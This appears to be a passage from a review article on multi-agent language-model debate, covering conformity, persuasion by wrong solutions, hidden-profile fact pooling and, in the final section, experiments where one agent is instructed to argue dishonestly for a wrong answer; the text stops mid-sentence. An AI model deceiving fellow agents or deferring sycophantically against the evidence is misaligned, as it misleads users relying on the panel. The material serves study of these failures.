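A safety report that counted only prevented collapses would give this rule a perfect score, although the rule lowers accuracy by 8.5 points. It prevents 251 collapses but loses 804 corrections, so it is worth using only if preventing a collapse matters at least 3.2 times as much as keeping a correction. The size of the accuracy loss depends heavily on which models are in the sample, since Qwen3-4B accounts for more than half of the lost corrections, while freezing makes little difference for Llama.

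Freezing only the risky debates would be better if a rule could identify them. The researchers tuned such a rule on the models' flip rates, each time testing it on a model left out of the tuning. Every version that froze any debates lost accuracy in tuning, so the selected rule never froze any. Another rule restored the initial majority whenever the first round changed it. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. But all the collapses in that set came from the four Qwen models with unfinished responses. After the rerun, the rule prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections.

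Hao and colleagues found the same problem with a different safeguard, a prompt that encourages independent judgement. They could predict fairly well which copies of GPT-4o would adopt another agent's answer, but much less well whether the change would be for the worse. When they used the prompt in the 20% of cases most likely to switch, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they used the answer key to select only agents that were initially right, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the highest-risk fifth of that group. A real system has no answer key, so it would need some other way of checking answers.

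### Why agents abandon right answers

An agent may conform, changing its answer because the others hold a different one, or it may be persuaded by a faulty argument. It may also change its answer because it was asked again or the prompt got longer, regardless of what the other agents wrote. These causes need different remedies, but an ordinary debate doesn't separate them.

To separate them, Hao and colleagues took questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed and gave each agent three separate chances to revise the same first answer: one with no new information, one with the other agents' answers, and one with their answers and reasoning. The table lists each change under the least informative condition that produced it. It covers 3,370 of 5,200 cases; in most of the rest, the agent never changed its answer.

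| What the agent saw | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Others' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Agents made more changes with no new information than in the other two groups combined, and those changes helped more often than they hurt. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones only in the last group, which isn't a typical sample because it contains only agents that had kept their answers in both of the other conditions.

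**Conformity.** The middle row is the clearest evidence of conformity, because these agents saw the others' answers but no arguments. Of the agents that kept their answer when revising alone, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others' answers. Whether switching helps depends on whether those answers are right. In a further test, the researchers chose how many of four other agents would give the right answer. The agent's revised answer was right 5.6% of the time when none did, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

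In the ordinary discussions, almost half of the agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when revising alone had no correct answer among the others to adopt, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. But GPT-4o's choices did not depend only on how many agents gave each answer. Among agents whose first answers had equal support, wrong agents adopted an available right answer about nine percentage points more often than right agents adopted a wrong one.

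Researchers often call this behaviour sycophancy, a word first used for models that agree with a user at the expense of the truth. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), by Yao and colleagues, applies it to agents that defer to one another. According to Wynn and colleagues' summary of the results, agents disagreed less as debates went on, and this decline was associated with lower accuracy. The association alone doesn't establish that deference lowered accuracy, since bad arguments could also have persuaded the agents.

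Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often an agent adopted the most common answer from the previous round. In their panels of ten, the rate reached 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on difficult exam questions. It was still 77.2% when each agent saw only two of the other nine responses, so limiting the number of messages is a weak defence. But the rate also includes agents that follow a correct majority. On arithmetic problems, Qwen agents followed the most common answer 73.4% of the time, yet they fixed 18.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 6.9% of their right ones.

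**Persuasion by bad arguments.** In another experiment, Hao and colleagues presented the correct answer to each model as its own earlier answer and had one other agent support a wrong answer in one of four ways. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 cases.

| What the other agent provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
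| A claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong solution | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A plausible wrong solution was the most effective message for getting each model to switch answers. Empty text that looked like reasoning swayed GPT-4o but made DeepSeek less likely to switch. The switching rates are much higher than in ordinary debate because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving way. For the same reason, the table doesn't establish that GPT-4o is the most easily swayed of the three models. The plausible solutions were longer than the other messages, so length may explain part of their effect.

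Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured persuasion inside three small open models by comparing the probability a model gave to another agent's answer with the probability it gave to its own earlier one. Showing Qwen3.5-9B only the other agents' answers multiplied its odds of switching by about 1.8. Showing it their reasoning with the final answer line removed multiplied the odds by about 3.7. Reasoning usually reveals the answer even without that line, so some of the second effect could still be conformity.

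Agents often settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning of their own. Batra and colleagues showed this by making agents answer as soon as they had read the messages. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed while revising alone. The gap was also large in Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% and 12.6%) but smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% and 35.4%). An agent's written explanation is therefore unreliable evidence of why it changed its answer.

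The supposed source of a message also mattered. All three models gave more weight to an agent described as having a strong track record, and this affected them more than whether the agent was described as a professor or a member of the public. They also gave identical text considerably more weight when the prompt labelled it as their own earlier response, which partly counteracts conformity.

Even the wording of a request can change a model's answers. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues neutrally asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they explicitly asked it to reconsider. Models also differ in how often they change their answers. On the exam questions where agents had disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when revising alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

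Adding text to a prompt can lower accuracy even when the text is unrelated to the question. On arithmetic problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels of Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% after private revision, 31.3% after reading reasoning about unrelated problems and 20.7% after discussion. Unrelated text was therefore enough to cause more than half of the drop from private revision to discussion. Qwen2.5-7B did better with unrelated reasoning (63.2%) than with private revision (61.0%) or discussion (58.8%). The unrelated messages may have contained useful examples of arithmetic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

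### Stronger agreement on wrong answers

Collapse is the most visible harm, but a discussion can also harm a panel that was already wrong. If two agents answer 8 to the party question and one answers 10, the user can see from the split vote that the answer may be wrong. If the dissenter then switches to 8, the panel's answer stays the same, but the user no longer sees any disagreement.

Batra and colleagues found that discussion increased the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, compared with the same agents revising alone, in all three of their models. The increase was 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Discussion improved accuracy only slightly over the initial vote, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Llama.

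Panels that started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. In longer runs of twelve rounds, at least 94% of the panels that initially disagreed became unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents revised alone. On questions with known answers, three agents amounted to 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes after discussion, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after private revision.

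Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence after discussion than before it. A system that reports the agents' agreement as a measure of confidence should use their first answers, given before they saw each other's.

### The argument that discussion changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, presents a theorem that discussion alone does not raise an agent's expected chance of being right. As a simplified example, suppose that each of three agents copies the previous answer of a randomly chosen panel member, possibly itself. If two agents start out right, each agent has a 2/3 chance of ending up right, so the expected number of right agents is still two.

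The majority can still change. It stays right with probability (2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27, or 74%, and collapses the other 26% of the time. A panel that starts with one right agent and two wrong ones corrects itself with the same 26% probability. Corrections and collapses therefore balance if the two starting positions are equally common. If the panel starts right more often than wrong, collapses outnumber corrections, and one round of copying makes the vote less accurate.

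Real agents differ from this model in two ways. GPT-4o is more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one, which raises expected correctness. It also follows majorities more strongly than random copying would, which makes a correct majority safer but a wrong one harder to correct. When one of the four other agents was right, GPT-4o's revised answer was right 14% of the time, and when three were right, it was right 89% of the time. Copying one of the four at random would give 25% and 75%.

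The 804 corrections and 251 collapses in Li and colleagues' four open models are not enough to refute the theorem, because those debates had no comparison in which agents revised alone. The GPT-4o results show that simply asking again can fix more answers than it breaks.

### Discussion compared with an immediate vote

Wynn and colleagues compared the vote before and after discussion for ten panels that used different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons. All ten panels did worse after discussion on common-sense questions, seven did worse on general exam questions, and four did worse on school mathematics. Many of the changes were within the margin of error, since each run used 100 questions and the researchers repeated it five times.

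The largest losses involved weak models. On the exam questions, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0% for one Llama and two Mistral agents, from 33.6% to 24.4% for three Mistral agents, and from 65.8% to 58.8% for one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents. A group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points, so mixing models did not always hurt. Li and colleagues also tested three mixed panels on 200 questions each, and their scores changed by +7, +3 and 0 points.

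The school mathematics results may be better because an agent can check a calculation, as Agent B did in the party example. It is harder to prove that a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" rather than "falling apart". Wynn and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

The studies also gave agents different instructions. Wynn and colleagues asked for an updated answer, which invites a change. Li and colleagues told agents to change their answer only if they found a genuine logical error in their own reasoning, and otherwise to defend their position. The second instruction might prevent some collapses, but neither study compared the two on the same models and questions.

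### Discussion compared with private revision

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether agents do better by talking to one another or by revising alone and then voting. Bertalanič and Fortuna concluded that private revision is at least as accurate and uses much less compute. Li and colleagues found that discussion was more accurate in a later experiment, which included reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer). The table shows the accuracy of discussion minus that of private revision, in percentage points.

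| Study | Models | Agents per panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Three small open models | 10 | −27.6 to −1.7 |
| Hao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 | 0.0 |
| Batra and colleagues | Three small open models | 3 | Positive for Llama, inconclusive for the others |
| Li and colleagues | Ten open models | 3 | +1.4 to +4.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Six open reasoning models | 3 | +0.1 to +4.4 |

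The most extreme result, −27.6 points, comes from Ministral on arithmetic and is probably exaggerated because Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each response to 350 tokens. Reading other agents' messages made Ministral write more, so it often reached the limit before giving a valid answer. With the same limit on exam questions, 82.2% of its answers were invalid. After the researchers raised the limit for exam questions to 1,024 tokens, discussion trailed private revision by only 3.3 points. Without Ministral's arithmetic result, the range is −6.0 to −1.7 points.

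Ties account for much of the advantage Li and colleagues found. Their panels had three agents, and a panel whose agents gave three different answers counted as wrong. Suppose two agents answer 10 and one answers 8. If they revise alone and one of the first two changes its answer to 12, the panel is tied and counts as wrong. Agents that can see one another's answers usually converge, so they avoid ties whether or not they find the right answer.

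When Li and colleagues gave partial credit for ties (a third of a point for a three-way tie that included the right answer), discussion's advantage in the ten open models shrank to between −0.4 and +1.6 points. With Gemma-3-4B, it went from 3.3 points ahead to 0.4 behind. Discussion remained significantly ahead in seven of twelve comparisons, so ties don't explain all of its advantage. Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels had ten agents and broke ties by stated confidence, so they always reached a decision, and private revision lost no points to unresolved ties.

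The results for reasoning models count ties as wrong and have no partial-credit version, which can matter a lot. On difficult mathematics problems, three copies of R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 72 of 1,037 correct majorities and corrected only 22 of 80 wrong ones, yet accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.4%. These figures imply that about 91 panels that started without a majority ended up right. Settling undecided panels was therefore the main benefit of this discussion, and a table with just the four cells would leave it out.

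Reasoning models still collapse. Li and colleagues found both collapses and corrections in all eleven combinations of model, task and reasoning effort they tested. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, reasoned for longer, its collapse rate fell from 3.1% to 2.2%, but its correction rate also fell, from 16.0% to 12.2%. Private revision produced fewer right answers than discussion in all eleven combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in seven.

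Panel size might explain some of the remaining difference. When ten agents revise alone, the vote combines ten separate attempts, and discussion makes those attempts more alike. With three agents, there is less independence for discussion to reduce. Neither Bertalanič and Fortuna nor Li and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the number of agents. The messages also differed. Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before showing it to the others, which may have removed the steps that would have exposed a mistake.

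Private revision has a clearer advantage in token use. On arithmetic problems, a discussion among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B used 18,240 tokens per question, compared with 5,396 for private revision. Most of the extra tokens went on reading other agents' messages. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single agent ten times the usual space to check its own work, and on the exam questions Qwen scored 6 points higher this way than in a full discussion. Li and colleagues gave both arms the same number of model calls but did not test a single agent with a larger reasoning budget. Their results suggest that seeing other agents' answers can add a point or two for some models, but don't show that discussion is the best use of the extra computing power.

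### Picking the best answer

The benchmark *DeliberationBench* found that picking the best single answer worked far better than deliberation. Bertalanič and Fortuna's exam results show how large the gain could be. After discussion, at least one of ten Llama-3.1-8B agents had the right answer on 69.3% of questions, but the vote was right on 45.0%. For Qwen the figures were 74.3% and 60.7%, though lucky guesses inflate the gap for both models.

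On arithmetic problems, which have no answer options to guess from, discussion left fewer problems with at least one right answer than private revision did. With private revision, the share of problems that at least one Qwen agent answered correctly rose from 39.7% in the first round to 70.3% in the third. With discussion, it reached 66.3% in the second round and then fell to 64.5%. Ministral's share rose from 57.0% to 67.0% with private revision and fell to 53.0% with discussion, although the token limit probably contributed to that fall.

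A selector therefore does better when it can choose from answers saved both before and after the discussion. It also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Running a program or checking a proof can work, but a judge model may make the same mistakes as the panel.

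## Groups that miss a fact only one member holds

In the experiments so far, every agent received the whole question and could have answered it alone. A panel may also be useful because its members have different information. When an online shop stops working, for example, one agent may have the server logs and another the customers' complaints, and the cause may only be clear from both. A vote before discussion can't combine this information. Each agent has to share what it has, and the others have to take it into account.

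Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts all members share favour the wrong option and facts held by single members favour the right one. The experimenter knows in advance which facts have to come up, so a failure is easier to trace than on an ordinary exam question.

### A hiring decision with hidden facts

Suppose four agents must choose between two applicants, Moss and Reed, to run a warehouse. Eight facts bear on the decision, and each counts equally.

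| Fact | Favours | Known to |
|---|---|---|
| Reed has ten years' experience | Reed | Everyone |
| Reed can start immediately | Reed | Everyone |
| Reed speaks both of the staff's languages | Reed | Everyone |
| Moss has excellent references | Moss | Everyone |
| Moss halved accidents at another warehouse | Moss | Agent A |
| Moss already knows the stock software | Moss | Agent B |
| Moss's teams rarely lose staff | Moss | Agent C |
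| Moss has run a warehouse of the same size | Moss | Agent D |

Each agent knows three facts in favour of Reed and two in favour of Moss, so all four prefer Reed. If they voted immediately, they would all choose Reed, which would be wrong because the full list favours Moss by five facts to three.

One disclosure doesn't solve the problem. If Agent A mentions the accident record, the other three agents each count three facts for each applicant, while A still counts three for Reed and two for Moss. Everyone counts more facts for Moss only after three agents have disclosed their private facts.

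Private facts are also less likely to come up. If each agent mentions one of its five facts at random, a given shared fact comes up with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%, and a given private fact with probability 20%. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, described this imbalance and people's tendency to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. In the example, each agent prefers Reed but holds a private fact that favours Moss.

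Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight positive attributes and each rival had four. When every student read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In two other versions, each student saw only two of the best candidate's eight positive attributes, although the group together had all eight. Only 18% of 38 groups then chose correctly, even though the instructions warned students that their information might differ. In one of these versions, support for the leading wrong candidate rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. All seven successful groups included at least two students who preferred the best candidate from the start.

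Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, found that groups paid for choosing the best candidate still did so less often than they would have by guessing.

### Unspoken facts and disregarded facts

A group can fail because the agent with the decisive fact never states it, or because the others give it too little weight when they hear it. In the hiring example, Agent A might never mention the accident record, or might mention it and be told that Reed's experience matters more.

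Human groups can fail to share facts that only one member holds, and can fail to use those facts once they are shared. In *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) describe an analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies in which groups that shared more of their private facts made better decisions (a correlation of 0.56). They also cite an estimate that almost half of groups would fail even if members exchanged every fact, because people judge new information in light of what they already prefer. In one experiment they review, 40% of groups solved the task when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when preferences came first.

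Anthropic ran hidden-profile tasks with AI agents in August 2026. Groups of four chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing and buying property. Each model completed 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if a majority of its votes went to the better option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts succeeded close to 100% of the time.

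If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents choosing at random between two options would succeed 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time, so 36% is slightly above chance. By that standard, the weaker models were near or below chance, as one would expect if they mostly followed the misleading shared facts.

Anthropic compares these results to human discussions, in which members either never volunteer their private facts or don't press them once a consensus has formed. It doesn't report how often its agents failed in each way. The right remedy depends on the type of failure, because telling agents to share more won't help one whose facts the others ignore. Training agents to believe a lone dissenter more readily might help, but could also make them easier to deceive.

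### Whether the problem is sharing facts or using them

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tried to separate the two problems with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from human studies and kept 57 of 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% when given only their own share.

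Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion, 31 points below its score with all the facts.

On the three tasks they wrote themselves, the researchers also tested 24 groups of people. The percentages show how many individual members chose correctly.

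| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse than people after a discussion in which each member started with only some of them. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

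To find out why groups failed, the researchers changed the discussion on 18 tasks. In one version, after each round, a "secretary" agent summarised everything the others had disclosed. In another, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting. In a third, the system added all the facts an agent held to that agent's first message.

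| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Facts and doubts before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| All facts disclosed at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Li, Naito and Shirado conclude from the last row that agents can combine facts once they have them but fail to bring them out. The GPT-4.1 results fit this conclusion, but the secretary result complicates it for Gemini. The secretary could summarise only what agents had already said, yet accuracy rose by 54 points. Either many important facts had come up without changing the votes, or the summaries prompted agents to reveal more. Disclosing everything at the start also puts facts before preferences, an order that helped human groups.

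The size of these gains may not be typical. In ordinary discussion across the whole benchmark, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0%, far above its 17.3% on these 18 tasks. Agents were also prompted to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from mentioning facts that didn't support their current choice.

Simpler instructions helped less. On the three tasks that people also attempted, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered accuracy to 13.3%. Making one of the four agents a dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%, so a fixed dissenter isn't a reliable remedy.

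Agents have more reason to ask for missing information when they know the task is divided among them. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number when each agent holds only part of the list. In these tasks, no shared facts point to a wrong answer. The researchers ran groups of 2 to 100 agents with three open models and three ways of communicating, in 1,620 runs. Average success rates were 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B.

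Some of these tasks are hard even for one agent with all the data, but dividing the data made them harder. On the most demanding tasks, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.0% alone and 41.0% when two agents each held half the data. With an input large enough for 50 agents, a single agent scored 26.7% and the group scored zero.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but can't combine it, though their classification of about 300 runs is more mixed. In 37.2% of runs, agents answered before hearing from enough others. In 29.9% they ended with different answers, and in 28.6% they had all the data but calculated wrongly. A run could fall into more than one class. In one case of answering too early, an agent in a group of 100 contacted only 28 others and gave 208 instead of 114.

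The conclusion also rests on a gap between full and partial credit. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek earned 88.0% with partial credit but gave the exact answer only 62.0% of the time. This gap doesn't show that the agents had received the necessary facts, because partial credit on these tasks went to answers close enough to the correct one, and an agent can come close without having all the data. Silo-Bench provides evidence of both problems, and the more common one was stopping too early.

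Groups with a known expert provide the clearest evidence that agents disregard facts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent received the reasoning behind NASA's expert ranking. The group's ranking error was 78.7% higher than the expert's own when the others didn't know who the expert was, and 81.8% higher when they did.

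In one discussion, the expert explained that spacesuits already control temperature and refused to move a portable heater up the list. Another agent acknowledged the point but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Groups whose members proposed more compromises had larger errors relative to the expert (a correlation of 0.55), while groups that deferred to the expert more often had smaller errors. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors, but in this discussion the expert gave the relevant reason and did not persuade the others.

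Pappu and colleagues also used a version of Stasser and Titus's student election in which each agent had private information about a different candidate. Telling the group which agent knew about which candidate reduced its extra error from 66.0% to 17.3%, which was not clearly different from zero. Knowing whom to ask seems to have mattered a great deal here. Both experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old models.

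Groups that included newer models also failed to follow experts. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, at least one member initially had the right answer 47.5% of the time, but the group scored 28%. When the researchers used the answer key to name the best member for each question, the group's score rose to 36%, still below the 47.5% it would have scored by always following that member.

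### Facts that disappear during discussion

Even a fact that an agent states at the start of a discussion may be missing by the end. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed DelibTrace, a method for following individual facts through a discussion. They applied it to 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news articles, each with a yes-or-no question on which people might reasonably disagree.

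In one dilemma, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before an expensive holiday. The agents must decide whether she would be wrong to say nothing more and go without him. DelibTrace processes such a case in several steps:

1. GPT-5 breaks the background text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense on their own. It then merges overlapping facts and removes unimportant ones.
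2. GPT-5 marks a fact as critical if it could influence the answer to the question. There are about eight critical facts per case.
3. GPT-5 divides the facts into four overlapping sets. No set contains everything, but every fact is in at least one of them.
4. Each agent receives one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes an opening post that mentions all its facts.
5. For three rounds, each agent reads other agents' posts and rewrites its own view in one paragraph. The prompt tells it to keep its known facts and the details of the event as far as possible.
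6. After each round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts each paragraph still expresses.

The main score uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets have in common by the number in either set:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

For the group, X contains all the facts the agents had at the start, and Y contains every fact that at least one agent still expresses. If three of eight critical facts remain, the group scores 3/8, or 37.5%.

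Wan and colleagues also apply the index to individual agents, where it is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent starts with four facts, keeps all of them and learns four more. It scores 4/8, or 50%, although it has lost nothing. The individual scores therefore count some learning as loss, and the group score is the better measure of what was lost.

The opening posts together contained nearly all the critical facts. The next table shows the share of these facts that remained in at least one agent's paragraph after three rounds of discussion. In a chain, unlike in an open discussion, each agent reads only its immediate neighbours' views.

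| Model | Dilemmas, open | Dilemmas, chain | News, open | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.5% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 78.1% | 71.5% | 70.9% |

The largest losses, just over 72% of the critical facts, occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed news in a chain or a tree, where agents also read only their neighbours' views. Rewriting a paragraph three times could itself remove details, so the researchers included a control in which agents revised alone. In that control, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts on news questions, compared with 67.8% in open discussion, so most of the loss depended on reading other agents' views.

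The control doesn't show whether agents dropped facts to agree with the others or to fit a reply into a single paragraph. Writing style probably contributed. When the researchers asked the three models to describe news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

In DelibTrace, an agent also can't recover a fact once it has disappeared from every paragraph the agent reads. After the opening post, each agent's prompt contains its previous view and the views of others, but not the original list of facts. In HiddenBench, agents can reread the group's earlier messages when they vote. This may help explain why GPT-4.1 used facts so well in HiddenBench after disclosing them at the start, yet lost most of them in DelibTrace.

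### Whether the missing facts matter

A group can reach a sound decision without repeating every fact, so Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the facts still held by any agent would seriously mislead someone about the original case. It judged them misleading in 31.0% of dilemmas and 33.9% of news cases after one round, and in 64.5% and 58.4% after three rounds. Agents tended to keep general statements and lose specific details, so the remaining facts could all be true and still give the wrong impression.

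These figures depend on GPT-5's judgement of what is misleading. The labels for critical facts are also uncertain. In a human check, annotators' choices matched these labels 76.7% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

Another experiment used dilemmas on which nearly all people agreed and which a single model had answered correctly when given the full text. After discussion, the group answered 19.2% of them incorrectly, which shows that groups can get a case wrong even when the underlying model can solve it from the complete evidence. This figure isn't a net loss in accuracy, because the selection left no initial errors for discussion to correct. It also doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts, because discussion can change answers for other reasons.

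The agents' positions also became more alike as facts disappeared, which matters especially when agents represent different cultures. A reader who saw only the growing agreement might think the agents had combined their evidence.

### Design changes that kept more facts

The choice of model made the largest difference. In open discussions of news, Qwen kept more than twice as many critical facts as GPT-4.1. Letting every agent read every view helped GPT-4.1, particularly on personal dilemmas, but had little effect on the other two models.

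On news questions, a panel of different models kept about as many critical facts as one would expect from its members. The panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8%, while the three uniform panels averaged 56.2% in open discussion. The mixed panel kept more than a panel of three GPT versions, which kept 35.7%, but less than uniform panels of Gemini or Qwen.

Giving agents different personalities barely affected how many facts they kept. Agents told to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but did not consistently preserve more evidence, so a group can keep arguing after losing the facts that would help settle the argument.

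Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of evidence, explicitly tracking caveats and checking for missing facts before the group decides, but they didn't test these measures. A record that agents can reread would address the permanent losses in DelibTrace. It wouldn't help with a fact that no agent stated, or make agents give a recorded fact enough weight.

### What accuracy on ordinary questions leaves out

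Accuracy on ordinary exam questions doesn't measure how well agents pool information, because every agent gets all the information it needs and a panel can score well without sharing any. On HiddenBench, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower when the facts were split among agents, even after discussion, than when it had all of them.

Even on a hidden-profile task, the final score doesn't distinguish an unspoken fact from a disregarded one. An experimenter can tell them apart by giving the shared facts, and every private fact the agents stated, to a new agent that hasn't seen the discussion. Suppose the panel in the hiring example chooses Reed. If only Agent A disclosed its private fact, the new agent counts three facts for Reed and two for Moss, and should also choose Reed. In that case, the panel failed because its agents disclosed too little. If three agents disclosed their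 facts, the new agent counts four for Moss and three for Reed. If it chooses Moss, the discussion contained enough evidence for the right decision, and the panel failed to use it.

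## One dishonest participant in the discussion

In the hidden-profile experiments, every agent worked toward the right answer. Suppose instead that in the party example, Agent C works out the right answer, 10, but tries to get the panel to answer 8. It sends the others a neat calculation that leaves out the food, and defends that calculation in every round.

Like any other member, C reads messages, writes its own and states an answer. It can't rewrite the other agents' instructions or tamper with the vote count, so it can do harm only by persuading the others. Such an agent might come from an outside supplier, or an attacker might have gained control of its instructions.

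C's answer is always wrong, so counting it would lower the panel's score even if no other agent believed C. The main experiments on this threat therefore score only the honest agents.

### Separating lost help from added harm

A dishonest agent occupies a place that an honest one could have filled. If the panel then does badly, the cause may be the dishonest agent's arguments or the absence of an honest agent's help. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, separated the two with three panels that differ in one member:

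- The uniform panel has three copies of one model, such as Llama-3.1-70B.
- The honest mixed panel replaces one copy with an honest agent that runs a different model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.
- The dishonest mixed panel makes the same replacement, but instructs the new agent to argue for a wrong answer.

The agents answered mathematics questions, then revised their answers four times. The table shows the final accuracy of the original model's agents, excluding the added agent.

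| Original model and task | Uniform | Honest mixed | Dishonest mixed | Gain from honest agent | Harm from dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-1B, school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% | 3.6 | 6.9 |

When a dishonest gpt-oss agent replaced an honest one, the Llama-3.1-70B agents scored 49.3 points lower. Losing the honest agent's help accounted for 29.3 points of the drop, and the dishonest agent's arguments accounted for the other 20.0.

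An experiment with only two of these panels could mislead. A reader who compared only the two mixed panels would attribute all 49.3 points to the dishonest agent's arguments. For GPT-4.1, the dishonest agent would look harmless in a comparison of the uniform and dishonest panels, which would not show the 6.6 points that an honest agent in its place would have added. Without the dishonest panel, mixing models would look like an improvement with no risk.

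Nilayam and colleagues put more weight on another measure, the share of changed answers that are wrong after the first revision. For the Llama-3.1-70B agents, this share was 89.1% in the uniform panel, 35.2% in the honest mixed panel and 90.0% in the dishonest mixed panel. The dishonest panel was only 0.9 points worse than the uniform one, and the researchers conclude that a dishonest agent does harm mainly by removing the improvement an honest agent would bring.

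That conclusion depends on the measure. A similar share of changes ended in a wrong answer in both panels, but the agents changed 44.2% of their answers in the dishonest panel and only 12.3% in the uniform one. Changes that ended in a wrong answer therefore rose from 11.0% of all answers to 39.8%. The added harm accounts for about two-fifths of the total loss in final accuracy for Llama-3.1-70B and two-thirds for Llama-1B.

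The measure also affects the practical advice. Adding an agent of unknown honesty pays off on average if the probability that it is dishonest is below

gain / (gain + harm).

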